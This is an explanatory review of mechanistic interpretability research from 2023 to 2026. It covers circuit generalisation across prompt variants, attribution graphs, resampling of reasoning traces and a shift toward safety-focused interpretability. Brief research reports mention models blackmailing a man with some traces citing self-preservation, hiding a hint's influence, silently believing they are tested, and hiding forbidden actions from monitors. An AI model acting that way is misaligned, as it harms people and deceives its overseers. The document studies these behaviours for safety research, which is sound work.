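In 2023, Hanna and colleagues found that their greater-than circuit worked much better on some new prompts than on others. From 2024, researchers tested more directly whether one task uses one mechanism, by changing the prompts while keeping the task the same.

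### Prompts that repeat both names

The published algorithm for the Mary and John task discards every repeated name, so it gives no answer when both names appear twice. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) gives the example of adding "Mary was happy" to the usual prompt, just before John gives the drink. GPT-2 small still answers "Mary", with about 89% confidence.

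The study tested Wang and colleagues' circuit on two variants of the task. In DoubleIO, the indirect object's name appears twice, as in the example, and in TripleIO, it appears three times.

| Prompts | Faithfulness of the original circuit |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.895 |
| DoubleIO | 1.285 |
| TripleIO | 2.586 |

The algorithm would fail on the variants, but the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior* attributes this to ablation and calls it "S2 hacking", after S2, the subject's second mention. Only at that position does the circuit include the heads that detect repetition, so ablating the rest of the model removes the signal that "Mary" is also repeated and leaves only the evidence against "John".

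The high scores therefore don't explain how the intact model succeeds, because it still has both signals. New circuits for the two variants reused every head in the original circuit and added 10 or 20 connections. This supports the list of heads more than the three-step algorithm.

In 2026 a forum user tested a milder way of repeating the name on 128 matched pairs of prompts. In one prompt of each pair, the two people went to "Mary Park", and in the other they went to a place such as "Cedar Park". The extra "Mary" lowered GPT-2's logit difference by only 0.23 on average, and GPT-2 gave the right name the higher logit on 94.5% of prompts, compared with 95.4% without the extra "Mary". In Wang and colleagues' test, where a separate sentence repeated "Mary", the logit difference fell by about ten times as much.

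The duplicate token heads responded strongly to the "Mary" in the park's name, but the S-inhibition heads mostly kept attending to the giver. So repetition alone does not seem to make the model suppress a name, and the name's role in the sentence may matter. The test included no patching, so it cannot establish what the S-inhibition heads respond to instead.

### The same head with different inputs

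Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt instead of averaging across prompts. Their method, ACC++, starts from the attention heads that directly affect the answer. For each head, it looks for the smallest signals from earlier components that make the head attend where it does, then repeats the search on the heads that sent those signals. It needs one run of the model and no corrupted prompt.

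Researchers traced a circuit for every Mary and John prompt that each model answered correctly, then grouped the circuits by how many connections and signals they shared. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into two groups, one for each order of the names, and the wording of the template made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits formed many smaller groups that corresponded to the template's wording.

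Name mover head 9.9 appears in both of GPT-2's groups but receives different signals in each. When the giver's name comes first, as in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and head 9.9 attends to that mark. When the receiver's name comes first, the mark would point to the wrong person, and the head instead uses more general signals about repeated or parallel structure.

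This may help explain why Miller and colleagues found that the published circuit recovered more of the logit difference for one name order than for the other. A list of heads would show no difference between the two cases, because it leaves out the signals the heads send to each other. The descriptions of these signals, which another language model wrote, are less certain than the grouping, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive.

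A similar pattern appeared across languages. In mGPT, a multilingual model, circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts grouped first by name order and then by language. Circuits for different languages shared many components, but often not the signals between those components.

### Individual prompts and errors

A circuit can also fail on prompts from its own template. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) looked for the inputs on which the Mary and John circuit and the docstring circuit differed most from the full model. For both circuits, the worst results were far worse than the average. The Mary and John circuit did badly in romantic contexts, which suggests that it lacks a specific part, but other failures had no visible pattern.

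If a circuit is the mechanism behind the model's answers, it should also make the model's mistakes, which gives another way to test it. *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* ran GPT-2 small on about 9 million prompts and found errors on 1.348% of them. Many of the errors involved particular names, such as Lisa as the subject and Katie as the indirect object.

Average scores barely reflect whether a circuit reproduces the model's errors. In the 100,000 test prompts of *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026), the model gave 884 wrong answers, so a circuit that got all of those right but otherwise matched the model would differ from it in accuracy by less than one percentage point. The study therefore scores the errors separately, counting how often the circuit picks the same wrong answer as the model. The docstring task provides many more errors to compare, with 3,536 in 10,000 prompts.

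### One circuit for two tasks

Rai and colleagues began with a known mixture of two tasks. One was arithmetic, such as "10 + 50 =". The other was entity binding, in which the model has to recall what is in a box. For example, a prompt puts medicine in box D and a rose in box C, and ends with "Box D contains the". They ran EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B with 600 prompts, kept the top 5% of connections and measured normalised faithfulness on each task.

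| Circuit found on | Arithmetic | Entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The first two circuits are nearly useless on each other's task, and the arithmetic circuit does worse on entity binding than an empty circuit. The mixed circuit does well on both tasks. A researcher who saw only the bottom row might conclude that the model uses one mechanism for both.

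Of the connections in the mixed circuit, 28% also appear in both single-task circuits, 15% are shared with only the arithmetic circuit, 55% are shared with only the entity-binding circuit, and 2% appear in neither. This suggests that the search mostly combined the two single-task circuits within the same budget of connections.

Rai and colleagues looked for a circuit in GPT-2 small using a mixture of Mary and John prompts and repeated sequences of names. Once the Mary and John prompts made up 40% of the data, the circuit found on the mixture did as well on them as a circuit found on them alone, so the two kinds of prompt did not have to be equally common.

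The result depends partly on the search method. All ten mixtures that Rai and colleagues tested with EAP-IG gave circuits that worked on both tasks, but only seven of nine did so with the cruder EAP. With EAP, the circuit for the arithmetic and entity-binding mixture scored 0.71 on arithmetic and 0.08 on entity binding, so the search had in effect found a circuit for arithmetic alone. Rai and colleagues therefore say that the merging can happen without the faithfulness score revealing it, not that it always happens.

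### Thirty-two variants of four tasks

Arithmetic and entity binding are clearly different tasks, so Rai and colleagues asked whether the same thing could happen within a single task. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks. Some changed the difficulty, for instance by adding a third person to the Mary and John prompt. Others changed the sentence structure or the vocabulary, such as by replacing names with "Person X" and "Person Y".

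They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on other variants that differed in one respect. To judge a transfer from variant i to variant j, they calculated

shortfall = (score of j's own circuit on j) − (score of i's circuit on j)

A circuit's score varies with the choice of test prompts, so they measured this variation by resampling the 200 test prompts many times. They counted a transfer as failed only if the shortfall was larger than the variation, which was typically about 0.06. The table combines the outcomes for GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out tasks that a model could not do.

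| Task | Variants | Transfers both ways | One way | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 7 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 17 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 3 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 32 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the 136 pairs transferred in both directions. But 101 of the pairs come from entity binding, so the totals mostly reflect that task.

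One of the largest shortfalls came from changing which box the prompt asks about. Rai and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B lists of eight objects in eight boxes. On questions about the last box, the circuit found on those questions scored 0.93 and the circuit found on first-box questions scored 0.27, a shortfall of 0.66. Rai and colleagues describe this as the first-box circuit falling from 0.93 to 0.27, but their full results give that circuit 0.80 on its own prompts.

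Three of the seven pairs that failed in both directions involved the position of the box. Another three, one in each model, compared prompts that used names with prompts that used "Person X" and "Person Y". In GPT-2 small, the circuit for names scored 0.56 on the letter prompts, while the circuit for letters scored 0.83. On the name prompts, the circuit for letters scored 0.60 and the circuit for names scored 0.73. The seventh pair compared Mary and John prompts that had a third person with prompts that had an extra clause.

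Some of these failures were narrow. In one of the entity-binding pairs, the smaller shortfall was 0.059 and the allowance for chance was 0.053.

### Other explanations for the failures

Rai and colleagues acknowledge that when transfer works in only one direction, one mechanism may include the other. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for three people scored 0.98 on prompts with two people, higher than the 0.90 scored by the circuit for two people. The circuit for two people scored only 0.57 on prompts with three. The model may use one mechanism for both, with some parts that matter only when there is a third person. Rai and colleagues therefore treat only the seven cases where transfer failed in both directions as their strongest evidence for separate mechanisms.

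The transfer test also misses some mismatches, because a circuit fails only if its score is too low. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for lists of eight boxes had a normalised score of 1.98 on lists of two, while the circuit for lists of two scored 1.11. This counts as a successful transfer, although 1.98 is almost twice the model's own score.

Variation in the circuit search is harder to rule out. Rai and colleagues measured how much a score changes with new test prompts, but they kept the circuit fixed, and a new search on prompts of the same kind would return a somewhat different circuit. When they split one variant's prompts in half and found a circuit on each half, the two circuits shared only 58% of their combined connections. The median overlap was 55% for pairs that transferred one way and 45% for pairs that failed both ways. Because 55% is so close to 58%, the overlap figures add little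 to the case for separate mechanisms in the 86 one-way pairs.

Results on sequence completion are evidence that not every change of prompt brings a new mechanism. In this task, the model continues a repeated list of names, and the variants differ in how many earlier names it must match to find the right continuation. All nine pairs transferred both ways. This result is much narrower than the one for entity binding because it covers only three variants, which differ only in difficulty.

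Another reply is that patching results hold for the prompts a researcher used, as Heimersheim and Nanda had stressed. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior* likewise notes that there was no prior expectation that a circuit would generalise to other prompt formats. On this view, a circuit that fails on "Person X" was never supposed to explain such prompts. This is a fair defence of a carefully worded study, but a study defended this way cannot claim to have explained the whole task. The reply also does not account for the mixture experiment, where the circuit combined two mechanisms even though the test prompts were of the same kinds as those used in the search.

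### Grouping the prompts before the search

Rai and colleagues propose to sort the prompts first and then find a circuit for each group. They call this data-driven circuit discovery. Their version works as follows:

1. For each prompt, estimate the effect of every connection with EAP-IG.
2. Keep the strongest connections, up to 99% of the total effect, and record only which connections these are.
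3. Compress each record to 20 numbers, and use a standard clustering algorithm to group prompts with similar records.
4. Run an ordinary circuit search on each group.
5. Test every circuit on new prompts of each kind.

The algorithm does not receive the name of the task or variant. On mixtures of tasks, it never grouped prompts from different tasks together. In GPT-2 small, it made three groups of sequence prompts and four of Mary and John prompts. The resulting circuits worked on their own task and scored close to zero on almost all prompts from the other task.

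Within a single task, the results were weaker. For the seven pairs that had failed to transfer in either direction, the algorithm put the two variants into different groups, with some mixing in entity binding. But only four of the seven gave circuits that clearly worked on different variants, and random groups of prompts produced such a split in two of the seven. For the remaining pairs, the clustering was not consistently better than random grouping.

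Rai and colleagues also had to set the number of groups within tasks by hand, because their automatic rule typically made ten groups where there were two or three variants. A researcher with an unlabelled dataset would not know the right number, so these results show what the method can do under favourable conditions.

They therefore treat each group as a hypothesis about a mechanism. The effects are estimates, and the groups change with the choice of clustering method. Two prompts can also have similar patterns of connections for reasons unrelated to how the model solves the task. In the GPT-2 mixture, two groups consisted of "Person X" prompts, but only one of the two groups' circuits did best on such prompts. Step 5 tests the hypothesis. Even if a group passes, a researcher still has to work out what its prompts have in common.

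### Heads and neurons give different answers

Whether prompts seem to share a mechanism also depends on the size of the parts. Li and Subramani studied six tasks in five models. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they found a circuit, keeping the top 10% of parts. They measured how much of each circuit was made up of parts found in at least half of the task's circuits.

| Parts | Share of each circuit that recurs | Extra damage from removing the task's own circuit |
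|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLP layers | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Single MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

The first column of numbers gives medians. The second compares the accuracy lost by removing a task's own circuit with the average accuracy lost by removing the circuits of the other five tasks.

For heads and MLP layers, the prompts of a task appear to share most of one circuit. Prompts from unrelated tasks appear to share most of it too, since removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP layers. High reuse across prompts is therefore weak evidence of a mechanism specific to one task. It may reflect parts that the model needs for any text.

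Single neurons, by contrast, are much more specific to a task, but few of them recur from one of its prompts to the next. Sparse features, learned patterns of activation that researchers often use in place of neurons, gave similar results in a test on Gemma-2-2B. Li and Subramani conclude that neither single neurons nor larger parts give a circuit that is both stable across a task's prompts and specific to that task.

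### What to show before extending a finding

These disagreements depend partly on what it means for two mechanisms to be the same. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, takes up this question for different models. A researcher who studies GPT-2 small usually wants to learn something about language models in general, but rarely states which other models the finding should cover, or why. Trott lists five ways in which parts of two models can correspond:

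| Kind of correspondence | What the two models share |
|---|---|
| Function | The parts do the same thing |
| Position | The parts are at a similar depth |
| Development | The parts appear at a similar point in training |
| Relations | The parts interact with other parts in the same way |
| Configuration | The parts occupy similar regions among the model's weights or activations |

Trott considers function the minimum criterion, and probably the only strictly necessary one. The other criteria add confidence and make a claim more precise. With them, a researcher could say, for example, that the same kind of head appears in two models but at different depths.

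As a trial, Trott studied heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, in four sizes of Pythia with nine training runs each. These heads appeared at nearly the same point in every run, after about 2 billion tokens of training, but their layers varied. In the smallest model, the strongest ones were in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. So a claim about when such heads form would extend well to other Pythia models, unlike a claim about their exact location. Trott measured only where the heads attend and did not test whether their function matches across models, which is the one necessary correspondence.

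Trott mentions prompts only in a footnote, as a further source of variation, but the same distinctions are useful for prompts. Head 9.9 in GPT-2 small copies the receiver's name whichever order the names come in, so its function is the same. Its relations differ, because the signals that direct it come from different computations. Franco and colleagues' result therefore supports extending a claim about what the head does from one name order to the other, but not a claim about how it finds the name.

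Trott also suggests that mechanisms are most likely to generalise when their functions can be defined in terms of tokens and directly help predict the next token. The main example is the induction head. Sequence completion is the standard task for studying induction heads, and it was the only one of Rai and colleagues' four tasks on which every circuit transferred.

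## Longer answers and explanations without a fixed task, 2025 and 2026

Many behaviours researchers want to explain don't fit into one token. A refusal can begin with "Sorry", "No" or "I", and "I" also begins many helpful replies. A plan can shape a sentence long before the planned word appears. A reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, can produce thousands of tokens before the one a researcher would score.

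One solution is to turn the behaviour into a question with a one-token answer. In a preliminary study in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), researchers examined why a model withholds correct information from a user who seems to want it for something harmful. They wrote 129 two-option questions, then added a statement of harmful intent to each. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all of the questions correctly without the statement, but only 48.1% with it.

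Because the answer was a single letter, the researchers could score it and search for a mechanism. They found that features (learned patterns of activation) for harm detection and refusal together reduced attention to the correct option. Counteracting a single refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%.

Random guessing between two options is right about 50% of the time, so a model that no longer had the information could also score 48.1%. The recovery to 93% is better evidence that the model still had it. But the two-option format excludes most of what a model does in ordinary conversation, such as declining, giving a warning or answering only part of the question.

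### Scoring an answer of several tokens

Suppose a researcher asks a model which US city has the most people, and the model gives these probabilities to the start of its reply:

| Start of the reply | Probability of each token | Product | Sum of logarithms | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 0.40, 0.95 | 0.38 | −0.97 | −0.48 |
| New York City | 0.40, 0.95, 0.30 | 0.114 | −2.17 | −0.72 |
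| Chicago | 0.25 | 0.25 | −1.39 | −1.39 |
| Los Angeles | 0.20, 0.99 | 0.198 | −1.62 | −0.81 |

The score that takes the least compute uses only the first token that differs between two answers. For "New York" and "Los Angeles", it compares "New" with "Los". If their probabilities are 0.40 and 0.20, the score is ln(0.40 / 0.20) = 0.69. This is an ordinary logit difference, because both tokens follow the same text. If the wrong answer is "New Orleans", the researcher has to supply "New" and compare "York" with "Orleans", so the score no longer reflects how the model produced "New".

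Scoring one later token, as García-Carrasco and colleagues did with the third letter of acronyms, has the same drawback. In the city example, a patch could cut the probability of "New" from 0.40 to 0.10 and leave the probability of "York" at 0.95.

A researcher can instead supply the whole answer and add up the log-probabilities of its tokens:

ln p(answer) = ln p(token 1) + ln p(token 2, given token 1) + …

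This takes one run and no random sampling, but longer answers tend to score lower because every extra token adds a negative number. "New York City" scores −2.17, below "Los Angeles" at −1.62, even though the model is almost twice as likely to start its reply with "New York" as with "Los Angeles".

Dividing by the number of tokens corrects this case but creates another error. "Los Angeles" now scores higher (−0.81) than "Chicago" (−1.39), although "Chicago" is the more likely reply. "Angeles" is almost certain after "Los", so it barely changes the sum but doubles the number of tokens.

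In the sum, the ln Z terms cancel for "New" and "Los", but not for "York" and "Angeles", which follow different texts. Unlike a logit difference, the sum therefore depends on tokens outside the two answers, and researchers cannot divide it exactly between components. The sum also omits wordings that nobody supplied, such as "NYC" or "It's New York".

A researcher can cover every wording by letting the model write many full replies and grading each one. Searching the replies for "New York" would miss "NYC" and count "not New York" as a match. A judge, usually another language model, can grade both correctly, but it makes other mistakes.

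Sampling also adds noise. If the true share of correct replies is p, the standard error of the measured share over n replies is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

With 100 replies and a true share of 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points, and the standard error of the difference between two such sets is about 7. A researcher could not distinguish the effect of a patch that raises the share by 5 points from chance. With 10,000 replies per set, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.7 points, but a researcher who tests hundreds of heads would have to generate millions of replies. Graded replies also provide no direct gradient, which fast search methods such as edge attribution patching need.

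### Resampling a chain of reasoning

Despite the compute it requires, sampling is a natural choice for reasoning models, because the text they write affects the text that follows. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used sampling to measure the effect of single sentences. They ran a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model ten times on each of 1,000 mathematics problems and chose ten hard ones that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they kept one correct and one incorrect reasoning trace. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens.

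For every sentence, they measured its effect on the final answer as follows:

1. Keep the trace up to and including the sentence, and generate 100 continuations, each with a final answer.
2. Remove the sentence and generate 100 continuations from that point, so that the model writes something else in its place.
3. From the second set, discard continuations whose new sentence means much the same as the original.
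4. Calculate the KL divergence between the final answers in the two sets.

Suppose 80% of the continuations with the sentence end in "19" and 20% in "20", while without it the shares are 40% and 60%. The KL divergence is

0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.8) + 0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.2) ≈ 0.38

This measures how much the sentence changes the answers, but not whether it improves them. For 20 traces of this length, the procedure requires nearly 290,000 continuations.

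Earlier researchers had used a test that takes less compute, in which they interrupted the model after each sentence and made it answer at once. Bogdan and colleagues ran this test too, and found that calculations had the largest effect. With resampling, they had found that the most important sentences were those that set out a plan or expressed doubt, such as one that begins with "Wait".

In one problem, for example, the model has to say how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasons that five digits of four bits each make 20. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits. At sentence 13, the model starts converting the number to decimal, and the share of continuations that reach the right answer rises sharply. Forcing the model to answer straight after sentence 13 doesn't show this rise, because the model has not yet done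 the calculation that the sentence leads to.

Bogdan and colleagues compared the resampling results with an internal measure, for which they blocked all attention to one sentence and recorded how much the predictions for later sentences changed. The two measures correlated positively in 19 of the 20 traces, but the average correlation was only 0.20. Some disagreement is expected, because blocking attention measures direct effects and resampling measures total ones. The findings are also limited to problems on which the model's answers vary, because resampling cannot show which sentences matter on a problem the model always solves.

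A model may also repeat an idea after a researcher removes it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore measured an idea's resilience, which is the number of times they had to resample before the idea stayed out of the trace. In their scenario, a model can blackmail a man by threatening to expose his affair. For each of four reasoning models, they collected 20 traces that led to blackmail, generated 100 continuations per sentence, and had a language model sort the outcomes into six categories, from explicit blackmail to acceptance.

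Some traces contained sentences about the model's own survival, which suggest an obvious motive for blackmail. These sentences had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after about one to four attempts. Removing their content entirely changed the outcomes by a KL divergence of only about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect, partly because of how the effect is measured, since a trace with no plan to blackmail is unlikely to end in blackmail. The finding about survival is more informative because removing the stated motive could also have removed the threats, and mostly it did not.

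Macar and colleagues also tested the common practice of inserting a handwritten sentence into the reasoning. Sentences meant to discourage blackmail had little effect on how often it happened, whether they were handwritten or copied from other traces. When they instead sampled replacements from the model at that point and kept those with the intended meaning, some types of sentence eliminated the blackmail. An unnatural sentence can make an idea seem unimportant because the model ignores or corrects it. Unnatural activations also distort the results of ablation, but they tend to exaggerate a component's importance.

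Another of their experiments is a version of activation patching for text. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion, and found 40 questions on which the hint made the model choose that answer more often, by at least 10 percentage points. For each question they chose a trace that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the first part of the trace into a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 continuations, and repeated this for every possible cut-off point in the trace.

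The model gave the hinted answer more often as the researchers copied more of the trace. The rise was usually gradual, with no jump at any one sentence. Across the traces, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint. A task that scored one chosen token or sentence would have measured only a small part of the hint's effect.

### Attribution graphs

Resampling still requires a researcher to decide which outcome to measure. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers introduced attribution graphs, which start from one prompt and a token the model predicts, with no dataset, wrong answer or corrupted prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build a graph in four steps:

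1. Train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP layers using features. Only about a hundred features are active at each token.
2. Run the prompt and keep the attention patterns and layer norm values fixed. Wherever the features fail to reproduce an MLP layer's output, add the missing part as an "error node", which has no interpretation.
3. Start at the logit of the chosen token and trace back which features raised or lowered it, then which earlier features affected those.
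4. Remove the parts with little influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained.

The strength of a connection is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by a weight. If the activation is 3 and the weight is 0.5, the earlier feature adds 1.5 to the later feature's input.

With the error nodes, the output always matches the model's on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the graph shows the real mechanism. A more informative test leaves the errors uncorrected. Ameisen and colleagues ran this test on an 18-layer model, using prompts where it predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence. Their largest transcoder gave the same top token as the model half the time.

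Because the attention patterns are fixed, a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why it moved. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model adds "DAG", a single token apart from a marker for capital letters. The graph has paths to "DAG" from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", but "National" has almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" acts mainly by influencing the attention patterns. Such a graph would also omit most of the effect of the S-inhibition heads in the Mary and John circuit.

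Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using 30 million features. In one case, the model completed a rhyming couplet by following "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers traced back from the final word, expecting the model to choose a rhyme only at the end of the line.

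Instead, they found features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. To test whether the model used these features, they suppressed both and added a feature for "green" from another poem. This changed the probabilities of the last word only when they did it at the line break, not at the other tokens they tried.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the others, either the model didn't plan ahead or the transcoder had no feature for the planned word, and the method cannot show which. Across all their prompts, the graphs gave them satisfying insight about a quarter of the time, a figure based on their own judgement and not an error rate. They describe their published cases as a biased sample of successes, and say that even these capture only a small fraction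 of the mechanisms in the model.

Interventions on the original model are therefore essential. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph shows a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". They give the most weight to effects on the output, such as this one. Some of their checks on features inside the model agree with the graph automatically, because the intervention holds the activations in earlier layers fixed.

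Several groups have since rebuilt the method, according to Neuronpedia, an online platform for interpretability research. Circuit Tracer, an open software library, first supported small Gemma and Llama models and later Qwen3-4B.

### Explaining a whole model

An attribution graph explains one token on one prompt. A complete explanation would divide the whole model into understandable parts and describe how they interact on any text. Early researchers looked for these parts among a network's neurons, for example in image models. But many neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts, so researchers turned to methods such as sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild a model's activations from a small number of features.

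This approach has no task in the usual sense but still needs a dataset and a metric. The metric is often the rise in the model's prediction error on ordinary text when the rebuilt activations replace the real ones. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, argued that researchers were interpreting this number too favourably. By his estimate, inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer usually made a model only as good as one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power. A circuit of features needs autoencoders at several layers, which can increase the error further.

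Bushnaq also pointed out that a rise in error from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because improvements become harder as a model gets better. An autoencoder could miss half or even 90% of a model's features and raise the error by only a small fraction of a unit. A small average rise in error therefore doesn't show that a decomposition is nearly complete.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, proposed a return to studying a network's own neurons. Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for mixed neurons, which came largely from the image model InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in that model's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data. Cammarata thinks researchers can now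 understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the forum user testingthewaters (2026) welcomed Goodfire's results but questioned how far they go. One result was that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. The user recalled that researchers had wanted interpretability partly to explain unexpected behaviour in new situations and to anticipate problems nobody had seen yet. An average over a fixed dataset may include few such situations. Bushnaq's warning also applies here, since an average rise of 2.9% could hide a much larger rise in error on rare text.

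### The change of priorities in December 2026

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-standing main aim of complete explanation over the past year. The team now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new ways of describing what happens in a model at different levels of detail.

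The announcement gives practical reasons for the change. Models have become better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their text may reveal less of what they are doing. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, can do much more without written reasoning than earlier Claude models. Some AI systems have also attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why. Lindsey adds that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its activations into text is going better.

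In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. If the description leaves out too much, the second copy cannot rebuild the activation, so training rewards informative descriptions. No one has to choose a task or a correct answer.

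In checks of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but did not say so. The training rewards only accurate rebuilding and does not directly require a description to be true or even readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their findings with independent methods. Anthropic now bases some of its monitors on tools of this kind, although Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

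Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's change from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress on them. Neither team's decision proves that complete explanation is impossible, and a survey from November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), lists complete explanation as one of six current directions of research. The survey associates the pragmatic direction with proxy tasks, which are measurable substitutes for a real problem, so researchers who give up on complete explanation still have to define tasks.

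### Controlled tests and unexpected findings

A fixed task is useful because anyone can check whether an explanation fails. Researchers can hold the prompts constant, compare methods on the same score and repeat an experiment years later. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues checked a new search method against the Mary and John circuit of 2022, and all ten of the method's top-ranked heads in GPT-2 small belonged to that circuit. Researchers have no known answer to compare with an attribution graph of a new poem.

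But researchers can write a dataset only for a behaviour they have already thought of. Testing whether Haiku prefers "rabbit" to another word at the end of a line would not by itself have led them to look for "rabbit" at the line break before that line. Nobody would write matched prompts for a model's unspoken belief that it is being tested unless they already suspected the model had one. A fixed task can also mislead researchers about the components they find with it, as happened with negative head 10.7 on the Mary and John prompts.

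Results from open-ended methods are harder to judge because researchers choose which graphs to pursue, how to group the features and what to call them. A convincing explanation for one prompt doesn't show how many other prompts the researchers couldn't explain, which is why the estimate of one in four matters.

Open-ended methods are easier to score when researchers deliberately train a fault into the model, because they can then count how often a method finds it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a model trained to misbehave. Agents with access to the translated activations did better than those without, and they could succeed without seeing the data used to train the misbehaviour. However, a deliberately trained fault may be easier to find than one that arises by accident.

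An unexpected finding can also become a fixed task later. After Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku plans its rhymes, *What's the plan?* (2026) defined metrics for this kind of hidden planning and used them to compare language models. It reported planning circuits similar to those in Haiku.
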